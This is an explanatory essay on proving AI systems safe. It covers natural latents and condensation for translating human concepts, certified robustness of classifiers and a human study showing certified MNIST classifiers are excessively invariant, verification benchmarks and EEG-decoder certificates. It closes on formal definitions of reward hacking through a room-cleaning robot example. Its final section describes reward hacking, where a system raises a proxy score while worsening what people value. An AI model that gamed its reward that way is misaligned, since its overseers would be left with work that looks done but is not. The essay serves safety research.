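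Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect more than this. First, every mediating latent determines the natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest mediating latent, and a system with limited room between its inputs and its predictions would tend to store it. Second, the natural latent is the largest variable that every observation reveals, so a system that has to work when any one input is missing would tend to track it. They add that separately trained networks seem to converge on similar representations. However, they have not proved that training leads a network to store natural latents as separate variables.

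Even when both agents use natural latents, the latents match as wholes, not necessarily component by component. If the cameras share information about both people and lighting, Alice's natural latent has to include both. Bob's could be the same pair after the 45-degree rotation, which carries the same information. The engineers would need an identifiability theorem or some labels to pick out the part of Bob's latent that concerns people.

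### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Real observations rarely reveal a concept with certainty, so the paper also proves an approximate version. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about A that remains after seeing one of the observations, and let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation, both in bits. Then:

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias, or chance of landing heads, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A is the median of the first batch, which records whether most of its flips were heads, and B is the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch reveals A exactly. The second batch usually reveals it too, except when the coin is nearly fair, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits.

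A rough calculation gives the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in doubt for only about 6 per cent of coins, and for those the uncertainty is about one bit. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Half this bound also holds, because once the bias is known, the second batch adds no information about the first. Therefore H(A | B) = H(A | B, X₂), which is at most H(A | X₂) = 0.058.

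A guarantee in bits is hard to compare with a safety requirement, which usually limits how often something goes wrong. For a yes-or-no concept, the error rate of the best guess is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so a guarantee of 0.12 bits allows an error rate of up to 6 per cent. The error rate reaches 6 per cent when B settles the question 88 per cent of the time and leaves it at 50–50 the other 12 per cent. If "person nearby" came with this guarantee, the best possible translation could be wrong in 600 of the robot's 10,000 encounters a year.

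The error rate in the coin example is lower than the bound, since someone who knows the bias guesses the median wrongly only about 1.3 per cent of the time. But nearly all of these errors involve the 6 per cent of coins with a bias between 0.47 and 0.53, for which about one guess in five is wrong. This higher error rate isn't visible in an average over all coins. Safety, too, often depends on borderline cases, such as a worker who is only partly visible.

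Rare events are a bigger problem. A yes-or-no variable that is true in 1.6 per cent of cases has an entropy of only 0.12 bits, so a guarantee of 0.12 bits holds even if Bob's latent contains no information about the variable. Most emergencies are rarer than this. To limit the robot to one error in 10,000 encounters by this route, the engineers would need H(A | B) to be at most 0.0002 bits. In the coin example, the redundancy error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so the theorem would give that guarantee only with about 340 million flips in each batch.

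### When two observations share a natural latent

An exact natural latent may not exist. Suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1, equally often. If they always agree, their common value is a natural latent. But if they disagree in 1 per cent of cases, any redundant variable must have the same value for the outcomes (0, 0) and (0, 1), because the first sensor reads 0 in both. It must also have the same value for (0, 1) and (1, 1), because the second sensor reads 1 in both. The same reasoning applies to (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the variable has one value for all four outcomes and carries no information.

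This is a case of a theorem that Péter Gács and János Körner proved in 1973. In *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, Csirmaz (2023) states that two observations have a non-trivial common part only if the table of their joint probabilities splits into blocks that share no row or column. The common part accounts for all of their mutual information only if the observations are also independent within each block. Pooling a long run of independent readings does not increase the common information per reading. In the example, when the sensors disagree 1 per cent of the time, their mutual information is still 0.92 bits, but the common information that both can extract falls from one bit to zero.

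*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that the Gács–Körner measure is discontinuous in this way. Aaron Wyner's measure, which changes smoothly, is the least information a latent must carry to mediate between the observations. For the two sensors it is 0.99 bits. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects both measures to natural latents. A redundant latent can carry no more than the Gács–Körner amount, and a mediating latent must carry at least Wyner's amount, so an exact natural latent can exist only if the two amounts are equal. They are unequal for almost every distribution, including any two correlated normal variables that do not determine each other. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) therefore calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a distribution picked at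 random has zero probability of containing one.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting cases are usually approximate, and designed the theorem to tolerate errors. In the example, the first sensor's reading is still a natural latent to within 0.08 bits. The errors also depend on how the data are divided. For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, the bound is poor if each roll is a separate observation, but much better if the first 500 rolls form one observation and the last 500 another. In the post that introduced *Natural Latents*, they explain that an earlier version of the theory also allowed latents that the observations did not determine. They dropped this because it gave much weaker guarantees about translation. The theorem's usefulness for a safety concept therefore depends on how large the concept's errors are, and the coin example suggests that they would have to be very small.

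### Agents that predict differently

The theorem is less tolerant of errors in its other assumption, that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post by the theory's developers, gives a counterexample. A channel receives a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is an exact copy of the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he expects no relation between input and output. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

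The developers hoped that if the two agents' predictions were close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, their natural latents would be close too. In the example, the divergence is only about 50 bits, tiny next to a million. The gap grows with longer messages, so no general bound of this kind can hold.

Some commenters did not think this was a flaw. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment could lead neuroscientists to adopt a completely different theory of the brain, so small amounts of evidence should be able to change an agent's concepts. The same commenter doubted that two systems with slightly different training data would differ the way Alice and Bob do, since Alice and Bob expect very different things from the channel. For yes-or-no concepts, a stricter measure of closeness avoids the problem. If the two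 agents' probabilities for every event differ by at most t, then Bob's probability that f₁ and f₂ disagree is at most t higher than Alice's.

One repair the developers suggested is to build the latent in a standard way, by drawing a fresh value of each observation given all the others. They proved that the resulting latents are similar when the agents' predictions are similar, but the bound, which they call mediocre, gets worse as the number of observations grows. Another version of the theory replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant replied that this version tolerates approximate agreement.

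None of these repairs covers a system that predicts much better than people do. A participant in the same discussion concluded that if a superintelligence is not much better than humanity at modelling some part of reality, its latents for that part must approximately map onto human ones, and the person who replied confirmed this. In the guarded diamond example, however, the assumption of agreement fails for exactly the action sequences that are too complicated for people to follow.

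### Concepts as well-organised notebooks

A natural latent is a single variable, while a realistic model has many concepts that apply to different parts of the data. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers them together. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. Ordinary compression would shorten the total text, but it could leave everything in one file that a clerk has to fetch in full every time.

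In the mathematical version, the answers are variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and each notebook is a latent Y_T, where T is its set of tags. The latents tagged with a question must together determine its answer. For a set of questions S, the conditioned score is:

score(S) = sum, over every T that overlaps S, of H(Y_T | all latents whose tags include T and more)

Notebooks with more tags make those below them shorter, because the clerk will have both available. The score is always at least H(X_S), the total information in the answers. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every set of questions.

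For example, suppose three sensors each report two bits: a shared bit showing whether the warehouse lights are on, and a bit private to that sensor. If each sensor has its own notebook, a question about sensors 1 and 2 requires reading 4 bits, although the answers contain only 3 bits of information. Moving the lighting bit to a notebook tagged with all three sensors reduces the total to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits. This arrangement also reaches the minimum for every other set of questions, so it is perfect.

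In general, a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions. Any single answer must reveal every latent tagged with it, and latents may depend on one another only through latents with more tags. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess score into two errors that match these conditions:

score(S) − H(X_S) = H(latents fetched for S | X_S) + D

The first error is the uncertainty about the latents that remains after seeing the answers. The second, D, measures any dependence between latents that the hierarchy of tags does not explain. Neither can be negative, so if the score is low, both must be small. Small errors also imply a low score, but only under a stronger version of the first condition, and the errors add up as the number of latents grows.

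If two people each find a perfect condensation of the same data, their concepts match in groups, though individual latents need not match. Each group consists of a latent and all the latents whose tags include its own and more, and one person's group is a function of the other's corresponding group. In the sensor example, one person might store sensor 1's private bit, while another stores whether that bit equals the lighting bit. Both condensations are perfect, and each person can recover the other's latent by also using the lighting bit. But someone who read the second person's latent as "sensor 1 detects a person" would be wrong whenever the lights were in one of their two states.

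An approximate theorem covers imperfect condensations, in which information about a concept may leak into neighbouring concepts. Recovering one person's concept may then take a somewhat larger group of the other person's latents. The remaining uncertainty grows with the errors in the two conditions.

Natural latents are a special case of condensations. If a set of observations has a natural latent, then giving that latent all the tags and storing each observation in its own notebook produces a condensation with about twice the error. Conversely, the latents in a condensation that have more than one tag together mediate between the observations, but recovering them generally takes all but one of the observations. Together they form an ordinary natural latent if almost all the shared information is common to every observation. The exact theorem about two agents' natural latents then follows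 from the one about perfect condensations.

### Data that will not condense

Some data have no good condensation. For example, a lamp might have two switches and be on when exactly one is up, with each switch up half the time, independently of the other. Any two of the three facts (the two switch positions and the lamp's state) are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. A latent tagged with two of the facts would have to be a function of each, and independent facts share no information, so the latent would be constant. That leaves three latents of one bit each. Answering a question about all three facts then requires reading 3 bits, although the facts contain only 2 bits of information. Demski notes that cases like this can rule out even approximately perfect condensation.

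Demski has two further reservations about condensation as a model of thought. The clerks can follow any instructions, however much computation they take, so a concept counts as shared even when extracting it would be impractical. The theorems also need rules about tags and simultaneous questions that are hard to justify except by the results they lead to. A commenter who was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment similarly complained that their assumptions often restrict the theorems in ways that are easy to miss. Demski had replied to an earlier version of the commenter's doubts that condensation gives some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem similarly, because they provably do under some conditions.

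Scenes with objects of many sizes cause a different difficulty. Eisenstat's looser definition, almost perfect condensation, requires only that a latent be recoverable from any group of more than t observations tagged with it. To match latents one to one, the theory also requires them to be well separated, meaning that for any two latents, at least one has more than t observations that the other lacks.

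Suppose the observations are the colours of points in a picture, and two of the latents describe a tree and one of its branches. Every point on the branch is also on the tree, so separation requires more than t of the tree's points to lie outside the branch. Those points alone must reveal the tree's rough shape. They probably do if the branch is a twig, but not if it makes up a third of the tree. Eisenstat lists such scenes among the theory's open problems. A person half hidden by a shelf raises the same difficulty for the warehouse robot.

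Eisenstat expects a weaker match where scales blend into each other. In a random walk, for example, one person might describe the path by its position at certain times and another by its position at other times. No variable in the first description equals one in the second, but each variable in the first can be estimated well from a few in the second. Such a translation could still be useful, although a safety proof would have to refer to several of the network's variables for each human concept.

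There is little evidence from trained networks. Early experiments used the conditioned score to compare ways of extracting features from GPT-2, a small language model. Sparse autoencoders scored better than principal component analysis on the opening words of children's stories. When the model had to recall which of 50 words had appeared earlier, principal component analysis scored better, because a few broad distinctions give more information about which word it was than a few features that each detect one word. These results suggest that the score reflects real structure in the data, but they do not test the main claim, that two sets of latents with good scores will agree.

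### Consent and harm as test cases

The examples in these theories are mostly physical or statistical. Consent is a harder case. Suppose a hospital's AI system must book operations only for patients who consent. It has two records for each patient, a form and a transcript of a conversation with a doctor. Of 1,000 patients, 895 agree freely and 100 refuse, and both records show this. The other 5 agree in both records because a relative pressured them, which neither record reveals.

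The doctors' latent is "the patient consents", and the system's is "the patient said yes". We grant that both predict the records equally well. The system's latent is an exact natural latent, since it can be determined from either record and explains everything the two records share. The doctors' latent is approximate, with a redundancy error of 0.045 bits and a mediation error of 0.029 bits. The redundancy error is smaller than the coin's, and the theorem correctly guarantees that the system's latent determines consent to within 0.09 bits. Yet the system would book operations for all 5 patients who had not freely agreed.

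One commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* worried that several concepts might fit the same natural latent, which would make it a poor way to specify what people mean. Another replied that the million-bit example does not show this, because it involves two different distributions. The hospital example involves only one distribution, and both concepts fit it well. This is a version of the human simulator problem, since the records show what patients said and the doctors care about what the patients wanted.

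It would help if the hospital also had notes from a private talk with a nurse and messages that patients sent afterwards. If both revealed any pressure, consent would be redundant across the two. Any system that predicted them as the doctors do, and explained the whole connection between them, would then contain enough information to work out consent. The hospital would have to obtain these observations, which would play the same role as the warehouse engineers' radio tags, and make sure that the system had learned to predict them. But the guarantee becomes less reliable as the system improves, because a system that noticed signs of pressure that the doctors missed would no longer make the same predictions as they do.

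It is less clear that harm is a single concept to translate. A broken leg, lost savings and a damaged reputation leave different kinds of evidence, and each might have its own natural latent. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) starts from the simpler question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. Its theorem concerns a mixture of distributions, such as reports of incidents in hospitals, on roads and at banks. If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and stays so when the proportions change, it is approximately natural over each distribution separately.

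A commenter on *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* illustrates this with an average of several models of share prices. Suppose half of the prices are enough to estimate "market conditions", and learning one more price hardly changes the predictions for the rest. If this holds for every weighting of the models, then every model must include market conditions. The condition would fail if one of the models predicted each price at random.

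Engineers can use the theorem to check whether "harm" is one concept across the situations they have data on. They could vary the proportions of hospital, road and bank incidents and see whether the same latent still satisfies the conditions. A latent could pass this check and still be the wrong one, such as "someone complained", which would miss harm to people who can't complain. The result also applies only to distributions in the mixture. If an AI system caused a kind of harm that was absent from the incident reports, the theorem would not show that the latent covered it.

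## Certified classifiers that disagree with human judgement

Engineers who cannot establish what a network's internal variables mean can try to prove something about its answers instead. In certified robustness, people label an image, and a proof extends that label to every image close enough to it. This requires no translation between concepts, but it assumes that people would give all the nearby images the same label. In 2020, researchers showed that this assumption was badly wrong for one certified classifier.

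### What a robustness certificate proves

Certified robustness is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Each new defence tended to stop only the attacks its designers had in mind. Researchers therefore looked for proofs that cover every alteration up to a certain size, however an attacker finds it. If F is a classifier, x an image and ε the size limit, the certificate establishes that:

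for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x)

The double bars denote the distance between two images. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, so ε = 0.4 allows every pixel to change at once by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that change, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

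*Robust Privacy* (2026) sorts the methods into two families. Deterministic methods bound the network's calculations, as the tools in the verification competition do. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. That answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the top answer's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, r is 0.64. One pixel could change by 0.64, but if all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image change equally, each can change by only 0.023. Because the votes come from a finite sample, the certificate also has a small probability, which the user chooses, of being wrong.

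A robustness certificate does not show that the classifier's answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different answer. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may protect the wrong answer. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label has an unlimited certified distance.

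### The premise about people

Let O(x) be the label that people would give to x. A certificate protects their judgement only if O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ within the certified distance. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly but people would give a nearby image x′ a different label. Then:

F(x′) = F(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x′)

The certificate now proves that the classifier is wrong about x′.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways for a classifier to fail. Certified robustness rules out only excessive sensitivity, where a small change to the input alters the classifier's answer but not people's. A certified classifier can still be too invariant, which means it keeps its answer when a small change alters the answer people would give.

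*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a classifier of handwritten digits first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. If the original image is pure black and white, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 can't move any of them across the threshold, so the classifier's answer provably stays the same. But someone could turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes at a brightness of 0.4. People would see a 4, while the classifier would turn the added strokes black and give the same answer as it did for the 1.

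### The experiment with altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the premise held for real classifiers. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image data set on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. Many researchers considered robust classification on it close to solved.

The automated method starts from a test image, such as an 8, and searches for the most similar training image of another digit. It can rotate the training images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and slant or resize them to find a closer match. For the ℓ∞ distance, it moves every pixel of the 8 towards the matching image, by no more than 0.3 or 0.4. For the ℓ0 distance, it groups the pixels that differ most into clusters and tries copying different combinations of clusters. A generative model picks the combination that looks most like a real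 digit. The successful ℓ0 alterations changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The researchers made 100 altered images for each distance. One of them also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the distance limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a different digit.

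| Images | Share that people saw as a new digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90 per cent agreed on the other two.

The researchers then tested a classifier that other researchers had published in 2019, with a proof that it was at least 87 per cent accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original digit for 96 per cent of the 100 automatically altered images, roughly as the proof would suggest, but agreed with people on only 63 per cent of them (the paper's introduction gives 60 per cent). On the hand-altered images it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

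One would expect these scores from a classifier that always repeats its original answer, because people changed their minds about 37 and 88 per cent of the images. The proof is still correct, because it defines accuracy by the original labels. The altered images were chosen to cause errors, so they do not show how often the classifier would fail in ordinary use. Comparing these scores with the 87 per cent is still fair, because that figure was also a claim about the worst case. If the 50 hand-altered images are typical, people's judgement stays constant throughout the certified region for only about 12 per cent of digits. A classifier that gives a constant answer throughout that region could then be right everywhere in it for no more than that share of digits.

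### More robustness, less agreement

The same pattern appeared in classifiers whose robustness researchers had tested with attacks but not proved. The next table compares how often four of them resisted ordinary attacks with how often they agreed with people on images that had been changed into a different digit. Other researchers designed ABS to be robust, and Binary-ABS is a version that first turns every pixel black or white. The last classifier was trained on attacks of up to 0.3.

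| Classifier | Right under ordinary attack, 0.3 | Agrees with people, 0.3 | Agrees with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained on attacks | 92% | 0% | 16% |

The samples behind the last two columns are small, because people saw a new digit in only 21 and 37 of the images. But the researchers also trained a series of classifiers against attacks of increasing size, and agreement with people fell as the size grew. Even classifiers trained for changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than one with no defence. The classifier trained at 0.3 was right 92 per cent of the time under attacks of that size and 7 per cent under attacks of 0.4, so its robustness did not extend beyond the training distance. Excessive invariance did, since a classifier trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one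 to the new images at 0.3 and above.

A classifier can ignore the features that define a digit and still do well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a made-up task in which the true label is the sign of x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is always 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the curated data set its sign matches that of x₁ in 99.5 per cent of cases. A classifier that reads only x₂ is therefore 99.5 per cent accurate on that data set, and changing either feature by up to 0.99 cannot alter its answer. Yet changing x₁ by just over 0.5 flips the true label, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong about any input it gets right. MNIST has such features too. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, although it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general.

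### Why no simple distance works

No choice of ε can remove both failures if the distance measure does not match human judgement. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people label x differently. If the certified distance is smaller than ε*(x), larger changes that people consider irrelevant may still fool the classifier. If it is larger, the classifier must give x's label to some image that people label differently.

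Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is almost invisible. A classifier that gives the same label to every image within that distance of the original will call the pineapple a goldfinch, while one that doesn't may change its answer because of the noise. The same problem arises wherever the important object is small, such as a distant worker in the warehouse robot's camera image.

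A distance would avoid the problem if it matched human judgement exactly. By the paper's definition, this means that any two images with the same label are closer together than any two with different labels that share one of those images:

if O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x) ≠ O(x₂), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

The paper's lemma is that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given the distance, one could store one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. The nearest example would always be the right one, so ten stored images would be enough to classify every digit without error. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one could define the distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others. For the warehouse robot, a distance that matched people's judgement about whether someone is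 nearby would be a perfect person detector, so the engineers would not need to prove anything about their existing network.

The lemma concerns a distance that is right for every pair of images. A certificate needs only a region around each image in which people's answer does not change, so the lemma does not rule out useful certificates for small regions.

### Smaller distances and wider training data

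Tramèr and colleagues call for more careful choices of distance, and much current work does use smaller ones. The 2026 verification competition included classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the standard-sized network:

| Permitted change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
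|---|---|---|
| 2/255 (about 0.008) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 (about 0.03) | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The larger of these distances, 8/255, is about a thirteenth of the 0.4 used for the digits, which makes it much more plausible that people's judgements stay the same within it. Earlier studies cited by Tramèr and colleagues found that a change of 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower curtain, and that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. None of these studies shows people changing their minds at 8/255. But the guarantee comes with low accuracy, since the network gets more than two in five ordinary photographs wrong and has a certified correct answer for only about a third.

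Even a small certified distance can be too large for some images. Suppose a worker in dark clothes stands in an unlit aisle and changes no pixel of the robot's camera image by more than 0.03. If a certificate guarantees the answer "nobody here" for every image within that distance of the empty aisle, it proves that the robot will fail to detect the worker. Small distances also fail to cover many changes that people would consider trivial, such as moving the camera slightly to one side. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates usually don't cover rotations and shifts, and that current certified distances are often too small to cover even all imperceptible changes.

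More varied training data is another possible remedy. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted, then altered pixel by pixel. This made it harder for the classifiers to rely on accidental features, and their labels matched human judgement more often. Classifiers trained against large pixel changes still matched it less often than the undefended classifier did.

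*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of certificates, in which a larger certified distance means stronger robustness. This is reasonable as long as people would give the altered image the same label. Beyond that point, a larger distance means more images that the classifier provably gets wrong. Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that the word "guarantee" may give users a false sense of security and lead them to neglect other protections. They accept that any certified improvement makes a model somewhat safer, but worry that users will mistake a limited guarantee for a general one.

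### What verifiers can prove about perception

By 2026, verifiers could answer sufficiently narrow questions about some large networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about the competition's largest network, an image classifier. On a simplified object detector, it settled 66 of 72 queries, proving that at least one of the network's boxes would still identify the object after any permitted change. Traffic-sign networks with about a million parameters did much worse. The verifier found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness queries about them, and no tool proved any of the 45.

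Computing time also limits the results. At 2/255, one wider CIFAR-10 network had an ordinary accuracy of 85.4 per cent but a certified accuracy of 60.3 per cent. The certified accuracy may really be higher, because the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 14 per cent of the test images. Transformers were even harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 queries about two image transformers, although each had under 80,000 parameters and the permitted change was only 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. But the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose a tool that issues false proofs, because they had removed most images with known counterexamples.

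### Specifications in human terms

These queries still define the permitted changes by pixel distance. Researchers have also tried to write specifications based on changes that people would recognise, such as a different camera position or different wording.

The MetaRoom benchmark covers small movements of a robot's camera indoors. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to calculate upper and lower limits for each pixel as the camera moves, and gives these limits to the verifier. The best tools proved 93 of 100 queries and found counterexamples to 6. The specification is easy to understand, but it allows movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot travelling at one metre per second covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

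Another approach uses a generative network to produce the changes. In one benchmark, the generative network slants handwritten digits by varying amounts, and the verifier checks the classifier's answer across a range of the generative network's settings. Several tools settled all 72 queries, proving 64. The result covers the slanted digits that the generative network can draw, which may not include all those that people write. Other benchmarks, including one for an aircraft controller, use generated camera images in the same way, so their results depend on how well those images match real ones.

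Text has no natural equivalent of brightness, so the safeNLP benchmark measures changes in a representation of the text. One of its two data sets concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, a question that European law requires the chatbot to answer truthfully. The designers produced variants of each question with typing errors, substituted words and new phrasings that were meant to keep its meaning. A language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained these lists. A verifier then checked whether a small classifier gave the right label throughout the box. The winning tool settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

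A box in this space only roughly captures a meaning. In two dimensions, the smallest box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1), which may represent a sentence about something else or no sentence at all, so a counterexample there might be harmless. A phrasing the designers did not think of could also lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The certificate therefore depends on whether the language model places sentences with the same meaning close together, which is again the problem of matching concepts.

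*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) changes the noise used in smoothing to follow the ways real images vary. In a test on photographs of faces, as the noise increased, ordinary smoothing certified more of the faces without a smile and fewer of those with one. Its overall certified accuracy of about 45 per cent came largely from faces without a smile, so it had moved towards giving every face the same label. The new method kept useful certificates for both labels over a wider range of noise, but it depends on a learned description of how faces vary.

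For collisions, engineers can use laser distances instead of learned descriptions, as Corsi and colleagues do. But many safety rules, such as giving way to an ambulance, depend on recognising what an object is.

### Certificates for decoders of brain signals

A certificate can also fail to protect people because it proves too little about the answer. Bindra (2026) examined this problem in *When Certificates Fail*, an audit of decoders that read electrical signals from the scalp. In the main experiment, nine people imagined one of four movements. For each person, Bindra trained EEGNet, a neural network decoder with 2,484 parameters, on one recording session and tested it on another.

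The certificate was a bound on how far the network's outputs can move. Multiplying bounds for the individual layers gives a number L such that:

‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ L × ε, whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here m(x) is the list of scores for the four movements, and δ is the change to the signal. Bindra checked this inequality and separately searched for changes that would make the decoder choose the wrong movement, using 40 steps of optimisation and two starting points. The check passed for all nine people at every size tested, while accuracy collapsed:

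| Size of change | Mean accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 5.7 |
| 0.10 | 48.5% | 11.0 |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 25.7 |
| 0.50 | 17.2% | 42.3 |
| 1.00 | 3.0% | 56.4 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. As a control, Bindra trained decoders on shuffled labels. Their accuracy of 21.8 per cent was close to guessing, which suggests that the original decoders had learned something real.

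The premise about people holds here, because the right answer is the movement the person imagined, and changing the recording afterwards cannot alter it. But there was no proof that the decoder's answer stays the same. Suppose L is 10, the change ε is 0.25 and the top two scores differ by 0.5. The bound then allows the scores to move by 2.5, far more than is needed to reverse their order. To certify the answer, the gap between the scores would have to exceed √2 × L × ε, or about 3.5. Bindra also calculated this stricter test, and no signal passed it for a change of any size above zero.

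The audit is therefore weaker evidence against robustness certificates than its title suggests. The inequality holds for every network whose L is calculated correctly, so passing the check does not show whether a decoder is safe. Only the stricter test corresponds to certified robustness, and it correctly certified nothing. Bindra acknowledges that the bound is loose and that tighter methods might certify some signals. Two older kinds of decoder also lost 33.5 and 24.4 percentage points at a change of 0.25, but Bindra did not apply the certificate to them, so these results show only that the vulnerability is widespread.

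The same decoders also failed without an attacker. Strong random noise reduced EEGNet's accuracy by 30.9 percentage points, noise in one band of brain-wave frequencies by 31.9, and the loss of half the channels by 28.7. Users of such a device are more likely to encounter a loose electrode than an optimised attack, so its specification would have to cover such faults. Bindra applied the faults after the signals had been cleaned and standardised, so a real device's filters might reduce the damage or increase it.

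## Proofs about goals that are only proxies

Some guarantees concern the goal a system pursues instead of the answers it gives. Engineers might prove, for example, that a robot's behaviour earns the highest possible score under a formula. The proof can be correct while the robot does the wrong thing, because the formula is usually a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for things people value but can't measure directly. When a system raises its score in a way that makes things worse by the standard people care about, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

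### A definition of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. A reward function R assigns a numerical reward to each action in each situation. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each situation. Its value J(π) is the average total reward it earns, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

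J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy π in the set to another policy π′ increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. A pair is unhackable in an uninteresting way if one of the reward functions is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order.

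The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each cleaned room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true value falls from 2 to 1, so the pair of proxy and true value is hackable.

A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone. Any change that raises this proxy adds at least one of those rooms and loses at most the kitchen, which is worth no more. Small changes in the true values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. Suppose the proxy counts all three rooms equally, but the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. This proxy is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom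 scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the attic and bedroom are together worth only 2.5.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

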